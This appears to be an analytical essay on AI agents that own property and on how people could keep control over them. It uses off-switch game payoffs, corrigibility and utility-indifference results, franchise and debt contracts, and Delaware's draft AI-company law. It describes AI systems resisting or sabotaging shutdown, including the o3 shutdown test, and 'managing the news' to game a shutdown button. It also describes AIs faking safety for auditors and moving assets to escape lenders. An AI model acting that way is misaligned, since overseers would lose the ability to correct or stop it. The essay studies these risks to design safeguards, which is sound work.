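The strongest claim concerns Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents with wallets compete and reproduce. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* states that these agents pay for their own computing and that no human can intervene to stop them. This is plausible for the keys but less so for the hardware, which somebody has to run. People also influence the next generation. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent can produce two children once its token reaches a set valuation, and token holders vote on the children's purpose. Qu and colleagues add that most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually issuing novelty tokens, so a change in a platform's rules could ruin them.

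Developers who want to profit from an agent have a reason to keep some control over it. Qu and colleagues describe a shared wallet, from which the developer can withdraw the agent's funds, and a taxed wallet, from which the agent passes on part of its surplus. They expect these to appear before fully independent wallets because the developer earns something from them. They also argue that a developer gains from making an agent independent, since a platform can then no longer shut it down. But the developer could remove the platform's ability to shut down the agent and still keep its own. Ordinary commerce shows even less sign of independence. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), on payments between software agents, treats the legal principal as a person or an institution throughout.

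### The off-switch game

An AI that people can switch off might still try to stop them from doing so. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem with a robot that has a plan and a human who can switch the robot off. The robot can carry out the plan immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is because nobody can write down everything a person wants.

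Suppose the plan has a 70 per cent chance of leaving the human 30 better off and a 30 per cent chance of leaving the human 50 worse off, and that it earns the business a profit of 20 either way. The table compares the robot with an AI that owns the business and cares only about profit.

| | Plan is good for the human | Plan is bad for the human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts at once | 30 | −50 | 6 |
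| Robot proposes and waits | 30 | 0 | 21 |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner acts at once | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Owner proposes and waits | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Owner switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The robot's payoffs are the human's gains and losses. The owner's are its profits.)

The robot gains 15 by waiting, because the human stops only the harmful plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If *U* is the plan's value to a human who always chooses correctly, waiting beats the robot's next best option by the smaller of

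E[*U* | *U* > 0] · Pr(*U* > 0) and E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · Pr(*U* < 0).

In this example, these are 21 and 15. Neither can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

The owner loses 6 by waiting. Its profit doesn't depend on what the human wants, so it learns nothing useful from the human's choice and sometimes loses 20 because of it. This assumes that the owner knows what the plan will earn, can disable the switch without losing anything, receives nothing if the human stops it, and doesn't care about the human at all.

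Whether the AI defers depends mostly on how much we assume it cares about the human. Suppose the AI holds a share *s* of the profit and gives the human's gains and losses a weight θ relative to its own income. When the plan is bad, acting is worth 20*s* − 50θ to the AI and waiting is worth nothing, so it will wait if θ is at least 0.4*s*. A full owner has to care about the human at least 40 per cent as much as about its own income, and an AI with a half share at least 20 per cent as much. An AI without a stake will wait if it cares at all. An AI with a larger stake can therefore still defer, but it has to care more about the human.

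The owner's choice also depends on the other assumptions. It would wait if it expected a penalty of more than 6 for disabling the switch, provided that people could detect the tampering and the AI could pay. It would also wait if it received slightly more than 20 in compensation for each shutdown. If the plan might lose money, an owner would want advice from a human who knew the market, but it could hear the advice and then decide for itself, without giving the human a switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a similar point about their robot, which learns about the human's wishes only from the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then choose.

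The robot's deference also weakens when people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, waiting is worth 21 − 36*p*, so the robot will wait only if *p* is below about 42 per cent. A robot that is certain the plan is good won't wait if there is any risk of error. This is sometimes sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off-switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, with a fallible human, an AI will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off for designers, because an AI that is too unsure of what people want is too inefficient to be useful.

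Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that an artificial agent, unlike an employee, has no inherent conflict with its principal, and that the agent's goals diverge from the principal's only because the designer could not fully specify its reward. Selling the firm to such an agent would create a conflict of interest. This objection is weaker for an AI that already has side projects, because it may have reasons to resist being switched off even without a stake in the firm.

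### Whether most goals favour staying on

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that self-preservation would be useful to a machine with almost any goal, even if it didn't mind being off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to money and computing power, which help with most goals, and AI researchers call the general pattern instrumental convergence. If the argument is right, an AI could hold on to property without wanting it for its own sake. Ownership would also make this behaviour harder to notice, because an AI without property must usually break a rule to accumulate resources, whereas an owner could do so through what looks like ordinary saving.

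Some writers doubt that AI systems have such motives. *The Authority Resolution Framework* holds that an agent pursues the objective people configure and has no independent interest in consolidating authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also denies that an artificial agent has interests of its own, and attributes its departures from the principal's wishes to other causes, such as information the principal never sees. Neither really answers Omohundro, whose argument requires only that shutdown would frustrate the agent's configured objective. A developer may even make survival itself an objective. Qu and colleagues list long-term survival and sustained revenue as typical objectives for the agents they describe, and warn that an agent seeking revenue could drift into spam or phishing if those paid better.

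The evidence is mixed. The test in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism fits Omohundro's argument, but a contrived test is a poor guide to how an AI would pursue most goals. By contrast, the shopkeeper Claudius sold goods below cost, so it evidently did not treat money as something to protect. Truth Terminal's stated wish for legal rights is weak evidence either way because, as Ayrey told Walker, it has also claimed to be a forest and a god.

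Competition could produce resource-seeking agents even if few start out that way. In Spore.fun, agents that perform badly die out and those with valuable tokens reproduce. Over enough generations, this should favour any behaviour that raises the token's value, including holding on to resources, even if no agent reasons about its own survival. AI agents that owned nothing have also acted outside their authority, so people can lose control of an agent without giving it ownership.

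### Rights with an off-switch

Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others have opposed rights for AI partly because they fear those rights would outlaw an off-switch. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that the law already has the tools to reconcile AI rights with an off-switch. They ask what the law, mainly in the United States, should do if somebody builds an AI that deserves rights, but they don't recommend building one or favour rights for current systems.

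Their answer depends on the type of legal person. A state creates a corporation and can dissolve it at its discretion, so they see no off-switch problem for an AI with corporate personhood. A natural person has rights that the state recognises but doesn't create. They suppose that an AI of this kind has a right to continued existence. Permanent deletion would violate that right, but a pause that preserves the AI's weights (its learned parameters) and current state would not. A pause restricts only liberty, which states already restrict through quarantine, involuntary commitment and pre-trial detention.

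Under the proposed procedure, a trusted AI that isn't itself a person would watch for signs of danger and quickly suspend any system that showed them. AI persons would also promise to report dangerous tendencies in themselves. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, with an agent chosen in advance representing the suspended AI because it is unconscious. Reviews would recur at intervals, and the government would have to justify each extension, because an endless pause amounts to deletion. An AI that had already done serious harm would face a trial with a higher burden of proof, and courts would treat permanent deletion like a death sentence.

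Alexander and Simon acknowledge that researchers worry less about legal permission than about whether a capable AI would accept shutdown. They argue that with a guarantee of revival, an AI would lose less by accepting shutdown, perhaps less than it would by resisting. They support this by saying that a system's willingness to be shut down in the off-switch game depends on how bad shutdown would be for it. This misdescribes the robot in that game, which counts only the human's gains and losses, but it fits the profit-seeking owner in the table well.

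Suppose the owner's business is worth another 200 in future profits, all of which deletion would destroy. Waiting for the human's decision then costs the owner 30 per cent of 220, or 66. If the law guarantees revival and the business survives the pause, the cost falls back to 6, which removes most of the reason to resist. But if customers leave during the pause and the business loses half its value, waiting costs 36 even with the guarantee. Alexander and Simon compare suspension to dreamless sleep and suggest that a suspended system loses no future opportunities. That is more convincing for a system without property than for one with a shop and a lease, unless a trustee can keep the business running.

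The state's power to dissolve a corporation is formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Dissolving the company doesn't stop a program running on a rented server. If the company's money pays for the server and that money is all in one country, the program will soon stop anyway. But suppose an AI owner has a company and 40 in savings in each of three countries, can run in any of them, and spends 10 a month on computing. One country dissolves its company, takes the 40 and closes the local servers. The AI still has 80, enough to run elsewhere for eight months with no new income.

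All three countries would have to act at about the same time to stop this owner. Each can dissolve only the company it created, and one of them may not want to. Chesterman thinks that if one state made an AI a legal person, other states would probably recognise it too, so a single permissive country could be enough. The others could still close its servers and bank accounts on their own territory and press stablecoin issuers to freeze its tokens. But they could not arrest it, as they can a human owner who spreads assets across borders.

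Treating this AI as a natural person would not solve the problem, because suspending the copy in one country would leave the others running. The AI probably wouldn't qualify as one anyway. Alexander and Simon expect an AI person to have a persistent identity, and their clearest example is a robot that stores its memory and does all its thinking on its own hardware, and can't be backed up. A court can find such a robot and switch it off. An AI owner running on rented servers in three countries would more likely remain a corporate person.

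## Ways to give an AI a claim while people keep control

People who keep the power to stop an AI owner don't have to go to court in three countries to get it back. But an AI will work less hard for profits that people might take away. How much less depends on when people can use that power and what the AI gets when they do.

### What a right to take over costs

Suppose the AI buys the project from the running example, but people may take the proceeds with probability *q*, whatever the AI does. A success is then worth only 100(1 − *q*) to the AI on average, so it chooses an effort of 0.8(1 − *q*). The joint surplus is

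40(1 − *q*²).

| Chance that people take the proceeds | Effort | Fee the AI will pay | What people take later | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 per cent | 0.72 | 32.4 | 7.2 | 39.6 |
| 25 per cent | 0.60 | 22.5 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50 per cent | 0.40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

As with hold-up, the AI pays less at the start and people collect more later, so only the fall in effort is a real loss. That loss is 2.5 of the 40 if the chance of a takeover is 25 per cent, and 10 if it is 50 per cent, the same as with a hold-up over half of each success.

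Small risks lose little value because, at an effort of 0.8, a little more effort adds about as much to cost as to output. Dropping from 0.80 to 0.79 loses 1 of expected output but saves 0.99 in the cost of effort, whereas dropping from 0.41 to 0.40 loses the same output and saves only 0.51. AI safety researchers call the performance that people give up for safety a "safety tax". Here the tax for a 25 per cent chance is about 6 per cent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that people can better judge whether such a tax is worthwhile once they know where resistance to shutdown comes from and how far it extends.

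The low figure depends on three assumptions. First, somebody must still get the output. If people stop the project and nobody gets it, the surplus is 40(1 − *q*)², which is only 22.5 when *q* is 25 per cent. Second, the AI must be able to adjust its effort by small amounts. If it can choose only between 0.8 and 0.4, it will work at 0.8 until *q* reaches 25 per cent and then drop straight to 0.4, reducing the surplus by 10. Third, *q* must not depend on the results. If people are more tempted by a large success than a small one, the AI has a reason to avoid large successes.

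The calculation also assumes that the AI cannot resist human control. An AI that holds 100 and faces a 25 per cent chance of losing it would spend up to 25 on a reliable way to keep people out. The calculated cost therefore applies only if people can actually exercise control, not if they merely have a contractual right to it.

### Franchising

Fast-food chains have long given operators a large stake while keeping a good deal of control. The franchisee owns an outlet and keeps its profit after paying fees to the franchisor. According to *The Role of Residual Claims and Self-Enforcement in Franchise Contracting* (Lafontaine and Raynaud, 2002), these fees are normally 6 to 10 per cent of revenue. The franchisor owns the brand and the business methods, sets standards, inspects the outlet and can end the contract.

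In Lafontaine and Raynaud's model, a franchisee who pays a given share of sales reduces effort by the same proportion, just as the AI does when it faces a takeover with probability *q*. A fee of 8 per cent would reduce the running example's 40 by only about 0.3. That figure understates the loss, because franchisees pay fees on revenue, not profit. If an extra dollar of sales costs 70 cents in food and wages, a fee of 8 cents takes more than a quarter of the remaining 30 cents. Giving up that fraction of the gain would reduce the 40 by 2.8.

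The franchisor could avoid even this loss by charging a fixed price and no royalty. One reason it doesn't is that its own work matters too, and a franchisor that has already collected all its money has little reason to look after the brand. When both sides are risk neutral, the best share for the franchisor is

*b*² / (*a*² + *b*²),

where *a* and *b* measure how strongly the franchisee's and the franchisor's efforts affect sales. If the franchisee's effort matters three times as much, the franchisor should get a tenth. For an AI operator, a royalty would give the developer a reason to keep improving the model and to watch what the AI does.

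Lafontaine and Raynaud argue mainly that the franchisee's claim to the profits makes control necessary. Suppose a franchisee saves 5 by buying cheaper meat. He loses 2 because some of his regulars stop coming, and the chain's other outlets lose 20 between them because customers distrust the name. He gains 3, but the chain as a whole loses 17. A manager on a fixed salary would gain nothing from the cheaper meat. Franchisees also tend to charge more than is good for the chain, and may refuse to sell new products that aren't profitable in their own neighbourhood. A developer whose model runs a thousand shops would have the same problem, since customers cheated by one copy might avoid all the others.

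The remedy is to make the franchise worth more to the franchisee than his next-best option, and to threaten to take it away. If inspectors catch half of those who buy cheap meat, the franchise has to be worth at least 6 more than that option. The profits motivate the daily work, which the franchisor can't easily watch, and the threat of termination enforces rules that an inspector can check. Spanish notaries work under a similar arrangement. They keep their clients' fees, but they also verify contracts for the benefit of the public, which a notary interested only in fees would neglect. Restrictions on entry make the position worth keeping.

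The evidence supports this account fairly well. Studies that Lafontaine and Raynaud cite find that McDonald's and several other chains leave their franchisees with more than they could earn elsewhere. Chains run more of their own outlets in American states that restrict termination, and franchisors based in such states charge higher fees. These states may differ in other ways, but both patterns are what one would expect if franchisors rely heavily on the threat of termination to control franchisees. In *Incentive Contracting and the Franchise Decision* (2000), Lafontaine and Margaret Slade survey research on different industries and periods. They find that the results usually agree with each other, but acknowledge that the theory fits them less well. In particular, riskier outlets don't pay the higher royalties that a theory based on risk aversion predicts.

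Klein (1995), in *The economics of franchise contracts*, shows that conflict can arise from sources other than a shared brand. Suppose a franchisor sells a product to its franchisee for $4.50, and the franchisee sells it for $5. A customer values it at $4, but $3 of marketing would persuade him to buy. The franchisee won't spend $3 to earn 50 cents. But if the product costs the franchisor less than $1.50 to make, the sale would be worth the marketing. An AI that resold a company's software for a small margin would neglect hesitant customers in the same way, even if it were the company's only reseller.

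Klein disagrees with Lafontaine and Raynaud about the large upfront payment that selling the firm requires. Klein argues that the payment does nothing to guarantee performance and makes it harder to terminate a franchisee who performs badly. Lafontaine and Raynaud reply, in effect, that a franchisee who has paid in full still has future income to lose. So does the AI in the running example, which has everything to lose once it has paid its 40. But a seller that has already collected the 40 could also dismiss the AI on a pretext and sell the project again. An AI that expects this will pay less, and courts that expect it may make dismissal difficult.

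A franchisor must also have a reason to keep leaving money with its franchisees. Lafontaine and Raynaud show that its promise to do so is credible only if the franchisee's future rent is smaller than the extra profit the franchisor expects from franchising the outlet instead of running it. Human franchisees often meet this condition because they work harder than salaried managers. If a company can get the same work from the same model without giving it a stake, the company has no reason to keep its promise, so the AI has no grounds to believe it.

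A dismissed franchisee can keep his kitchen and sell burgers under another name. The franchisor can protect the brand without his cooperation if a court will stop him using it. Similarly, if an AI resisted dismissal, people could withdraw its brand and its access to customers, but the AI would still be running.

### Options to buy the business back

A contract can also let people take over at a price agreed in advance. Suppose the AI owns the project and does the work. People then inspect the work before anyone knows whether the project will succeed, and they have the option to buy it for 80. If the AI's effort was 0.8, the project is worth 80 on average, so people lose nothing on average by buying it. The AI nets 40 after the cost of its effort, the same as it would average by keeping the project. If its effort was 0.4, the project is worth only 40 on average, people decline to buy, and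 the AI nets 30 on average, so it does better to choose 0.8.

In 1998 Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt showed that an option of this kind can lead both parties to invest efficiently when one invests before the other. The first party is motivated to invest because the second might otherwise not buy. After the purchase, the second party owns the business, which gives it a strong incentive to do its own part well.

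If the price is 60, people will buy as soon as the work is worth 60, so the AI stops at an effort of 0.6 and the surplus falls to 37.5. A price of 90 doesn't reduce effort, but the project won't be worth 90, so people who care only about money will never buy it. The arrangement requires that people can judge the work before the result is known, though they needn't be able to prove their judgement in court.

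The option can fail if people do better by letting it lapse and then bargaining. Suppose the project is worth half as much in the AI's hands as in theirs. After the option expired, the two sides would split the difference and settle on a price of three quarters of the project's value to people, or 60 for a project worth 80. People would therefore never pay 80 to exercise the option. An AI that foresees this works at 0.6, and the surplus is again 37.5. The renegotiable option in the earlier experiment with two language-model agents also failed to protect investment.

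Joel Demski and David Sappington analysed the reverse arrangement in 1991, in which the principal owns the business but can force the agent to buy it at a set price. In the running example, people would pay the AI a wage of 40 and keep the right to make it buy the project for 80. They have no reason to use that right if the AI works at 0.8. If it works at 0.4, they would make it buy a project worth 40 for 80, leaving it with a loss of 10 after counting its wage and effort. The AI therefore works at 0.8.

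This arrangement gives the right incentives to an agent who wants money and has enough of it to pay. It is close to the worst way available to control an AI. People respond to bad work by handing over the business, so an AI that wanted control more than money could get it by working badly.

An option to buy back the business is much better for human control, since people who use it end up in control. But it gives the AI a reason to work hard only if people decline to buy when the work is poor. People who fear what the AI might do next will want to buy even if its work is poor, and an AI that expects this can collect 80 without making any effort.

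### Paying an AI for its own shutdown

*Default and Renegotiation*, a 1998 paper by Hart and Moore, describes debt as a borrower's right to continue a project by making a fixed payment. It notes that a contract could instead give the investor the right to liquidate the project by paying a fixed sum. A shutdown price for an AI that owns a business would work like the second contract. People could stop the AI at any time, for any reason, but would have to compensate it for losing the business.

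Suppose the AI has finished the work and knows the result. It holds 100 after a success and nothing after a failure. In the last column of the table, people then shut the AI down one time in four, regardless of the result.

| What people pay at shutdown | AI's gain from shutdown after a success | AI's gain from shutdown after a failure | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −100 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A flat 80 | −20 | 80 | 0.6 |
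| The project's current value | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Flat shutdown compensation of 80 equals the project's average value at the efficient effort, but it doesn't reward effort, because the AI gets the same amount whether it worked hard or not. It also gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown after a success and to provoke it after a failure. If the AI could always provoke a shutdown, a success would be worth only 20 more to it than a failure. Its effort would be 0.16, the surplus would fall to 14.4, and people would pay an average of 67.2 in compensation.

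Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove a general version of both results in *Corrigibility*. They consider an AI that gets a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses its shutdown button. If the reward is too low, the AI will give up something of value to make a press less likely. In the running example, an AI that has succeeded has an even chance of being shut down, in which case it would receive 80. It would give up anything up to 10 to remove that risk. If the reward is too high, the AI will try to get someone to press the button. They point out that an AI that can't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that people press it.

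Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, along with another objective to pursue while it can't bring this about. An AI capable enough to escape its restrictions would then use its abilities to turn itself off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends a similar proposal and argues that the danger of AIs manipulating people into shutting them down is not so serious, since an AI with access to its own off-button would press it. This may be a good safety device, but it would be an odd way to motivate an owner, because the AI would run the business only while it couldn't shut itself down.

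Paying the project's current value avoids both problems, but someone has to measure that value. Measuring it is easy once the money is in the account but much harder halfway through the project, when the value depends on how well the AI has been working. The AI probably knows this better than anyone else and has a reason to exaggerate. A sensible rule would let people shut the AI down first and settle the price afterwards, so that a dispute over the value couldn't delay a shutdown. This rule only works if the AI trusts whoever does the valuation.

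Even an accurate price covers only the lost profit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an AI could come to value staying on for its own sake. If such an AI values its own operation at 30, a payment equal to the value of the business leaves it 30 worse off. Once people switch the AI off, it also can't spend the payment, so the money would have to go to a successor or a cause it cares about.

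### Making the AI indifferent

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a way to compensate an AI without giving it money. In Armstrong's scenario, a person is ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against people. A capable AI would disable the explosives before doing anything else. Armstrong's solution is to change the AI's utility function, the rule it uses to rank outcomes, so that it doesn't care whether the explosives go off. The AI might still turn against people, but it would have no reason to disable the explosives first.

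The alteration relies on a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives with very high probability. Among all possible futures that share the same history up to the measurement, the AI's average utility is *U*₁ in those where the result triggers the explosives and *U*₀ in those where it doesn't. Armstrong adds *U*₀ − *U*₁ to the utility of every future where the result triggers the explosives, which makes the two averages equal. He proves that the AI's decisions before the measurement then don't depend on how likely the explosives are to go off.

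This amounts to compensating the AI for shutdown at current value, in utility rather than money. Nobody has to audit the business, because the correction uses the AI's own estimates. The correction also doesn't reduce the AI's effort, since the AI works as if the explosives will never go off. Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement to other random events because its probability stays fixed. If the AI could work out in advance that the explosives were certain to go off, the correction would require dividing zero by zero.

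Soares and colleagues apply the idea to a shutdown button. Write *U*ₙ for the AI's utility from normal work and *U*ₛ for its utility from shutting down properly. After a press, the AI receives

*U*ₛ + E[*U*ₙ | no press] − E[*U*ₛ | press].

The AI then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it won't sacrifice any *U*ₙ to change the chance of a press, but they also find two serious faults in this method.

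One problem comes from the term E[*U*ₙ | no press], which averages over only the cases where the button is not pressed. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the AI only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the only case without a press is heads, so it expects 10 however the coin lands. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news".

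The effect on a business would be worse than in the coin example. Suppose the AI in the running example builds an arm that presses the button whenever the project fails. The button then stays unpressed only if the project succeeds, which is worth 100, so the AI's expected payoff is 100 minus the cost of its effort. It therefore does best by working as little as possible while leaving some chance of success. The formula was supposed to leave effort at 0.8 but instead pushes it almost to zero.

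Armstrong's original design doesn't have this fault, because it compares only futures with the same history. It scores a failure the same whether or not an explosion follows, so the AI gains nothing by linking the two. Similarly, a shutdown price should depend on what has happened to the business, not on how the business does on average when nobody intervenes.

The other fault is neglect. Suppose the AI is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but Soares and colleagues show that it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to do so. The formula compensates it in full for whatever goes wrong after a press, so it has no reason to prevent it. An AI owner that hires other agents or moves to new servers would likewise have no reason to make sure that the button still worked. (Soares and colleagues mention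 a later version of Armstrong's method that avoids this fault but makes the AI act as if it held false beliefs.)

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a slight gain can be enough to make the AI avoid its shutdown button. In one example, once the AI reaches the point where people can press the button, it receives as much for shutting down as it would expect to get by continuing. It accepts shutdown if going around that point would leave it slightly worse off, but goes around if it can gain slightly by reusing the button's parts. Carey considers keeping the AI exactly indifferent at all times, but then it would often have no preferred action.

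Indifference removes an AI's reason to resist but not its ability to, which is the right choice if the method works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it also doesn't depend on the AI being unsure of its own goals, as deference does in the off-switch game. But the method requires someone to edit the AI's utility function, and a language model doesn't have an explicit one. Armstrong himself warns that an AI able to modify itself might undermine the correction, for example by valuing betrayal more in situations the correction doesn't cover.

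### Control that shifts on default

Lenders usually leave a borrower in charge until it misses a payment. In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton explained why such an arrangement can be efficient, and Hart's *Financial Contracting* (2001) gives a simple version of their model. In the model, an investor cares only about a firm's cash. The entrepreneur also gets private benefits that he can't share with the investor, such as the satisfaction of running the firm.

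Suppose these benefits are worth $100 to an entrepreneur who owns a tenth of the firm. If closing the firm would save $200, it should close, but the entrepreneur would gain only $20 from the savings and lose $100, so he would keep it open. If closing would save only $80, it should stay open, but an investor in control would close it. Neither should therefore have control in every case. The investor should have it in situations where maximising cash gives roughly the right answer, and the entrepreneur in situations where it would destroy a lot of private benefit, as long as the investor still gets her money back on average. (*An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, a comment on the original paper, shows that its main result about shifting control needs an additional condition.)

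Real contracts look quite similar. Hart describes a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. Investors often gain control of the board or the votes if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. When a company does very well, investors keep their claim on its cash but give up most of their control. Aghion and Bolton's model allows this pattern but doesn't require it, since a successful firm may also outgrow its founder. Hart suggests that the model leaves out effort, because a founder has little reason to work for a success that will get him replaced. *Financial contracts and contingent control rights* (Vauhkonen, 2003) extends the model to fit the pattern.

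In the running example, if people take over only after a failure, there are no proceeds for them to take, so the AI still works at 0.8. If the AI also loses a right to future projects worth 20 when it fails, a success is worth 120 more to it than a failure. It then works at 0.96, which is slightly too hard, and the surplus is 38.4. If people instead took over after every success, the AI would have no reason to work.

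For safety, though, a missed payment is the wrong test for when people should take control, because it shows that a business is short of money, not that it is dangerous. An AI that made its profits by defrauding customers would never trigger the clause. The venture capital pattern would give that AI more freedom as it grew richer, so people would have given up the right to correct it by the time they most wanted to.

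The trigger can also be a non-financial event, such as the drug approvals and patent grants used in the contracts in Kaplan and Strömberg's study. A contract with an AI could shift control to people after a failed safety audit or an unexplained transfer of funds. Suppose the test raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, however hard the AI works, and people then take the proceeds. By the first calculation above, the loss from reduced effort is 0.4 of the 40, which is worth accepting if the test catches much real misconduct.

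Both kinds of trigger give the AI a reason to manipulate the evidence. Hart notes that an entrepreneur who would lose control after a good result might throw away money to make the result look bad. An AI that would lose control after a failed audit will instead try to look safe. People would therefore need records the AI can't alter and auditors it doesn't pay.

A shift of control may also fail in practice, because the AI will usually know that it is going to miss a payment well before the lender does, and if it holds the keys to the assets, it can move them first. Lenders could keep the assets with a third party that releases them only while the AI meets its terms. They would then rely more on the AI never having full possession of the assets than on their right to take over after a default.

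## Who gets the profits and who decides in proposed AI-run companies

Lenders and developers can agree on clauses like these only with a party the law recognises. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI has legal personhood yet, so an AI could not sign the sale in the running example today. The usual approach is to attribute an AI's actions to a company or a person. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal refused to treat the airline's chatbot as a separate party responsible for its own statements.

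In 2026, lawmakers and scholars proposed several kinds of company for an AI to run. Delaware, the legal home of more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies, has a draft law dated 2 June, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill on 29 May. Two law professors and a philosopher, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, proposed an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. The table compares all three with the textbook sale. (The Argentine column describes the bill before the government retreated from part of it in August.)

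| | Delaware's AI company | Argentina's automated company | A-corp | Textbook sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the profits | The single human or corporate owner | Shareholders, or nobody outside the company if it has none | Human owners | The AI |
| Who runs the business | An AI agent | AI agents | The AIs that hold or share a digital key | The AI |
| Who can replace or stop the AI | The owner, state officials and a court | Shareholders, if there are any, and the state | The owners choose who first holds the key, and the state can revoke it | Nobody, under the contract |
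| Who pays for losses | The company, then the owner to an unclear extent | The company, from its assets | The company, and owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm | The AI, as far as its money goes |
| Who can change the rules | The owner and the legislature | Shareholders, if there are any, and Congress | The owners and the state, though the AI manager sets permissions inside the company | The AI |

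### Delaware's AI manager

Delaware's draft would create a form of company called an artificial intelligence company (AIC). Its owner, called the member, designates an AI agent as manager to run the business. An AIC has exactly one member, which must be a living person or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or limited liability company. Neither an AI agent nor another AIC can be a member.

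The member receives all the profits and bears all the losses. Either the AI agent or the member may decide when the company pays out money, but only the member can receive it. The AI therefore can't build up savings by withholding payouts. If the member dies, dissolves or becomes bankrupt and no new owner takes its place, the company dissolves.

The member can also dissolve the company at will, rewrite its statement of purpose, and change the agent's structure, abilities and training. It can usually retrain the agent without amending the operating agreement, which governs relations between the member and the company. The draft has no separate clause on dismissing the agent as manager, but the member's power to rebuild the agent completely has much the same effect.

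While the company has a manager, however, the member can't take over the daily running of the business, and the operating agreement can't change that. The member can write limits into the agreement that the manager must follow, but must think of them in advance. The AI makes any ordinary decisions the agreement doesn't cover. The member still has residual control in Grossman and Hart's sense, because it can replace the decision-maker or end the company, but it has few ways to reverse a single bad purchase.

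The AI has no stake, like an agent on a flat wage. The draft provides for monitoring instead, requiring the manager to document every action in a signed record and allowing the member to read any record the company keeps. These records can replace a stake only if the member can judge the work they describe.

An AIC could operate only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which a state committee may exempt a business from particular rules. To enter, the applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate the AI agent at the end of the trial, or earlier if officials withdraw their approval, and must describe its emergency measures. These requirements go further than a power to dissolve the company, because dissolution could leave the program running. But the draft doesn't require anyone to test that the agent can be terminated, although the committee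 could add such a rule.

Officials could suspend a trial and order the company dissolved if they had reasonable grounds to think the owner was breaking the law, straying from the approved purpose or harming the state's interests. Nobody could appeal the committee's decision to a court under the state's administrative procedure law.

The sandbox is narrower than the company form it would test. Chapter 81 of the draft allows an individual to own an AIC, but chapter 80 admits only organisations to the sandbox. It also allows trials only with "counterparties", which it defines as organisations. Read literally, this would rule out a shop like Andon Market, because an AIC couldn't sell to individual customers. Each trial could last up to 24 months, each new line of business would need its own application, and banking is excluded.

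### What Delaware's owner would have to pay

Under the draft, an AIC's debts belong to the company alone, and the member isn't liable for them "by way of contribution or otherwise". But the member must put in enough cash at the start and add money as necessary to keep the company "adequately capitalized". This means, among other things, that the company's assets must exceed its liabilities by at least a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. Creditors can enforce the duty to contribute.

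These provisions may conflict. Suppose an AIC with 60 in cash, no debts and a required minimum of 40 injures outsiders, who lose 200. To be adequately capitalised again, it needs assets of more than 240, so the member apparently has to add more than 180, and the victims can sue to make it pay that in. On that reading, the member's liability is effectively unlimited. If the clause protecting the member prevails instead, the victims collect 60.

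The answer would also affect how much care the company takes. An owner that must cover the whole 200 wants the AI to take the precaution from the earlier example, which costs 8 and saves that owner 16 on average. An owner that can lose only the 60 would rather the AI skipped it, because it saves that owner only 4.8 on average.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that the draft shields the member unless the member fails to capitalise the company or uses it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. It is unclear whether the shield covers a member that declines to add the 180, because that member has arguably failed to capitalise the company. The draft also makes an exception for a member that let the AI do business the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

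Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that if an AI has a legal form, its victims have a definite party to sue, and that a ban would push the same activity offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both have an interest in the proposal. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, who would chair the committee and set the minimum capital, and Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. Outsiders might also find the results of the trials hard to check, because the draft would exempt many of the records that companies submit from the state's freedom of information law (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

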